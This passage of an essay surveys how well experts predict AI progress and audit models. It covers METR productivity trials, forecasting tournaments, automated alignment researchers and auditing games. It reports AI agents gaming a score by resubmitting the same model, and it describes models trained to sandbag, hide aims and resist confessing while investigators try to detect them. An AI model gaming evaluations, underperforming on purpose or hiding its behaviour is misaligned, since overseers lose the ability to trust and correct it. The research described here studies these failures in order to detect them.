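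| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | 38% less | 74 minutes |
| Forecast by the developers | 24% less | 91 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less | 96 minutes |
| Measured | 19% more | 143 minutes |

The experts deliberated over their forecasts. The developers' estimate at the end is probably the closest thing in this literature to a test of intuition, because it reflects how fast the work had felt. It had barely changed from their original forecast, even after hours of using the tools.

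A developer who finishes a task with AI soon learns whether the code works but never sees how long the task would have taken without AI, just as a manager never sees how the people he rejected would have performed. The developers were mistaken about what was saving them time, but they were much better at judging what they could observe. They had a useful sense of which tasks were long, and their forecasts of how long each task would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with AI and without it.

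The confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2 to 39 per cent. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result elsewhere, because these developers knew their projects unusually well and the projects were large, with high standards. AI might save much more time for someone starting a small program or working on unfamiliar code. But the forecasters had been told about the setting, and most of the interval is far from the 38 per cent saving they predicted.

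METR (2026) ran a second trial from August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI (interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more), and the newcomers took an estimated 4 per cent less (15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). Both intervals include no effect. METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent said they had not submitted some tasks because they might have had to do them without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some developers from taking part.

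METR thinks the true saving was probably larger than the trial found, because the missing tasks were the ones developers expected AI to help with most. If the saving for the original developers was around 20 per cent by late 2025, their spring forecast had become roughly right because the tools had changed, without any improvement in their judgment. Someone who checked only the later result might conclude that these developers had a good sense of how much AI helped them.

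METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers, between February and April 2026. It asked how much more value they produced with AI, which may differ from how much faster they worked. The answers show what respondents believed, but the first trial gives a strong reason not to treat them as measurements.

### Forecasts of AI progress

Forecasts about the whole field reach further ahead. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran a tournament in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity. Some were superforecasters with proven records, and others specialized in subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They made forecasts and tried to persuade one another between June and October, so their predictions were slow and deliberate.

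By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had known answers. Specialists and superforecasters had done about equally well overall, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters underestimated it most. The specialists' knowledge may have helped them here, and general forecasting skill evidently didn't make up for the lack of it.

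Forecasts on a few questions about AI progress are not much evidence of anyone's skill, because the outcomes are related. If models improve faster than a person expects, that person's forecasts will be too low for mathematics tests, language tests and most other tests at once, which is closer to one mistake than to several. The mistake may also persist. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, which covers a 2026 survey of its expert panel, the Forecasting Research Institute says recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

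Forecasters in the tournament underestimated how well AI would do on tests, while the experts METR asked in its first trial overestimated how much AI would help programmers. Becoming more optimistic or more pessimistic about AI wouldn't correct both errors. Predicting AI's test scores seems to be a different task from predicting how useful it will be, even though the same knowledge of AI makes people feel qualified to do both.

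### One idea against 150 attempts

A researcher who proposes a method is making a rough prediction that it will work. For *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) collected 30 proposals covering seven problems, including deception and flattering the user. The proposals came from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years and had each written a paper on at least one of the problems. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea.

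Chen and colleagues carried out each proposal themselves, training a small model three times with different random settings. For every safety test, they calculated the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

A method's score on each problem was the geometric mean of the shares of the gap it closed on the tests, which is zero if any share is zero. A method that closed half the gap on two tests and none of it on a third would therefore score zero, although the ordinary average is 33 per cent. A method also scored zero if it clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

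On three of the seven problems, no human proposal both passed this check on the model's abilities and scored above zero. This is a poor result for people with relevant experience and a day to think. But the scoring was strict, and a failed proposal may have needed only one small correction, which its author would have made in ordinary research after seeing the first result.

The AI researchers, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, could revise their ideas, and their best method beat the best human proposal on all seven problems. The humans couldn't revise theirs, as in Anthropic's experiment on deception, so Chen and colleagues warn against comparing the two results directly. They add that the AI's figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Some of those methods will have scored well by luck. If 150 methods were equally good and random error in the scores had a standard deviation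 of three points, the highest score would be about eight points too high on average. Some AI agents tried to exploit this. Of 39 methods that Chen and colleagues identified as cheating, 26 came from agents that resubmitted the same model to try to get a better score.

Five AI agents working in parallel took 6.4 hours on average to overtake the best human proposal. Their first ideas were therefore probably not much better than the best human ones, and may have been worse. Most of their advantage seems to have come from being able to try something, see the score and try again.

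A second experiment tested the researchers' taste more fairly. Chen and colleagues started 30 AI runs from a human proposal and let the AI choose its own direction in 30 others. Both groups scored similarly, so knowing what an experienced person would try first did not help much on these problems. However, the AI could abandon the human idea after giving it a fair try, and it had read the same research literature in all the runs. The study also covers only problems with ready-made tests, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that stronger researchers with more time might have had better ideas.

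### How an auditing game works

None of these studies asked people to decide whether a model is safe, because somebody would have to know the right answer. An auditing game supplies one. It has three steps:

1. One team trains a flaw into a model, such as a hidden aim or a tendency to deceive, and keeps it secret.
2. Another team, which doesn't know what the flaw is, investigates the model for a limited time and writes down its conclusions.
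3. A referee compares the conclusions with the flaw and scores them.

Samuel Marks and colleagues published an influential game of this kind in 2025. Four teams investigated a model with a hidden objective, and three of them found it. But the game included no sound models, so any team that suspected something was wrong was bound to be right.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether investigators could tell when a model was hiding how capable it is, for example by failing a test of dangerous skills that it could pass. Three or four people prepared five models, of which two sandbagged in this way and three did not. They also gave some models harmless but odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. An investigating team of similar size had 160 person-hours to estimate how likely each model was to be sandbagging.

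The investigators classified only one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly labelled all three sound models as sandbaggers. Calling every model sound would have given them three right answers. In a second phase, with another 80 person-hours and the ability to train the models, they got two right. Taylor and colleagues stress that five models are too few to give a reliable success rate. Someone guessing at random would get at most one of the five right about 19 per cent of the time.

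The investigators raised false alarms because they relied heavily on reading transcripts, and the odd habits the other team had deliberately planted made sound models look suspicious. A sense that something was off had saved the captain in the hot, quiet house, but it was a poor guide here. The investigators were specialists working slowly and carefully, so the exercise did not test snap judgments, though first impressions may have influenced which transcripts they examined more closely.

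Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) turned the game into a standard test, *AuditBench*, with 56 models. They chose 14 behaviours, including flattery, secret loyalty to a country and opposition to AI regulation, and planted each one in four models, using two ways of teaching the behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess it.

Another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation, and it succeeded if a second AI judged that any of them described the hidden behaviour. The table shows some of the results.

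| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Summaries of 50 concerning or bizarre conversations | 30.9% |
| A tool that pushes the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |
| A helper that has the model continue many different texts | 58.0% |

The AI investigator sometimes did worse with more evidence. Conversation summaries helped it discover that a model gave in to users too readily (41 successes in 64 runs, against 17 without summaries), but distracted it from a model's concern with animal welfare, which it usually found by chatting with the model (37 successes, against 60 without summaries). Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools that turned up good evidence often failed to help because the investigator used them too little, couldn't separate signal from noise or drew the wrong conclusion. Human investigators may have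 similar trouble, but the study didn't test them.

### Whether the games can train people

Auditing games give alignment researchers a chance they otherwise lack to make repeated judgments about whole models and quickly get definite answers. A person who played often enough might develop skill, as a pilot does in a simulator.

So far, hardly anyone can have played enough of these games to learn which cues to trust. The main sandbagging game took 32 person-hours per model. At that rate, the 20 or so cases needed to confirm even a fairly strong cue would take 640 person-hours, not counting the work of preparing the models. The investigators in that game also didn't learn their results between the two phases, which made the second phase a cleaner test but gave them less chance to learn from the first.

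The models in *AuditBench* are public, so people could practise on them much more cheaply. But there are only 14 behaviours, so players would eventually recall the list instead of investigating. Every model also has a flaw, and wrong guesses aren't penalised, even when they are nine out of ten. Training this way would make people better at thinking of suspicions but wouldn't show them how often a suspicion is groundless. Games that include models without flaws, like that of Taylor and colleagues, teach that much better.

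Planted flaws may also differ from natural ones. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to underperform, or "sandbag," so the models could do it without writing out reasoning that an investigator might read. That could make a planted flaw harder to find than a natural one. However, a little training on correct answers always removed the planted sandbagging, and the researchers caution that this might not work as well on a model that had developed its own reasons to hide its abilities.

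*AuditBench* gives some evidence on how much the origin of a flaw matters. With the best tool, the investigator succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time on models that had learned a behaviour from documents describing it. The same tool helped much less with models that had learned from examples of the behaviour, and hardly at all when those models also had the stronger training against confessing. If the cues change this much between two ways of planting the same flaw, a player can't assume that the same cues will reveal a flaw that nobody planted.

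Emergent misalignment also means that the people who prepare a game may not know everything they have trained into the model. Before 2025, a team that fine-tuned a model on insecure code would have recorded "insecure code" as the correct answer, and would have marked an investigator wrong for reporting that the model was hostile to people in general. Sheshadri and colleagues checked their models for unintended behaviour, but such checks can only find behaviour that somebody thinks to look for.

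Past models could provide examples of flaws that arose naturally and have since been identified. Chen and colleagues suggest training an AI forecaster to predict each new generation's failures from what developers knew about the previous one. Researchers could practise on the same records by writing down their predictions before seeing what went wrong. But there are few generations to practise on, and the people with the most reason to do the exercise already know how the famous cases turned out.
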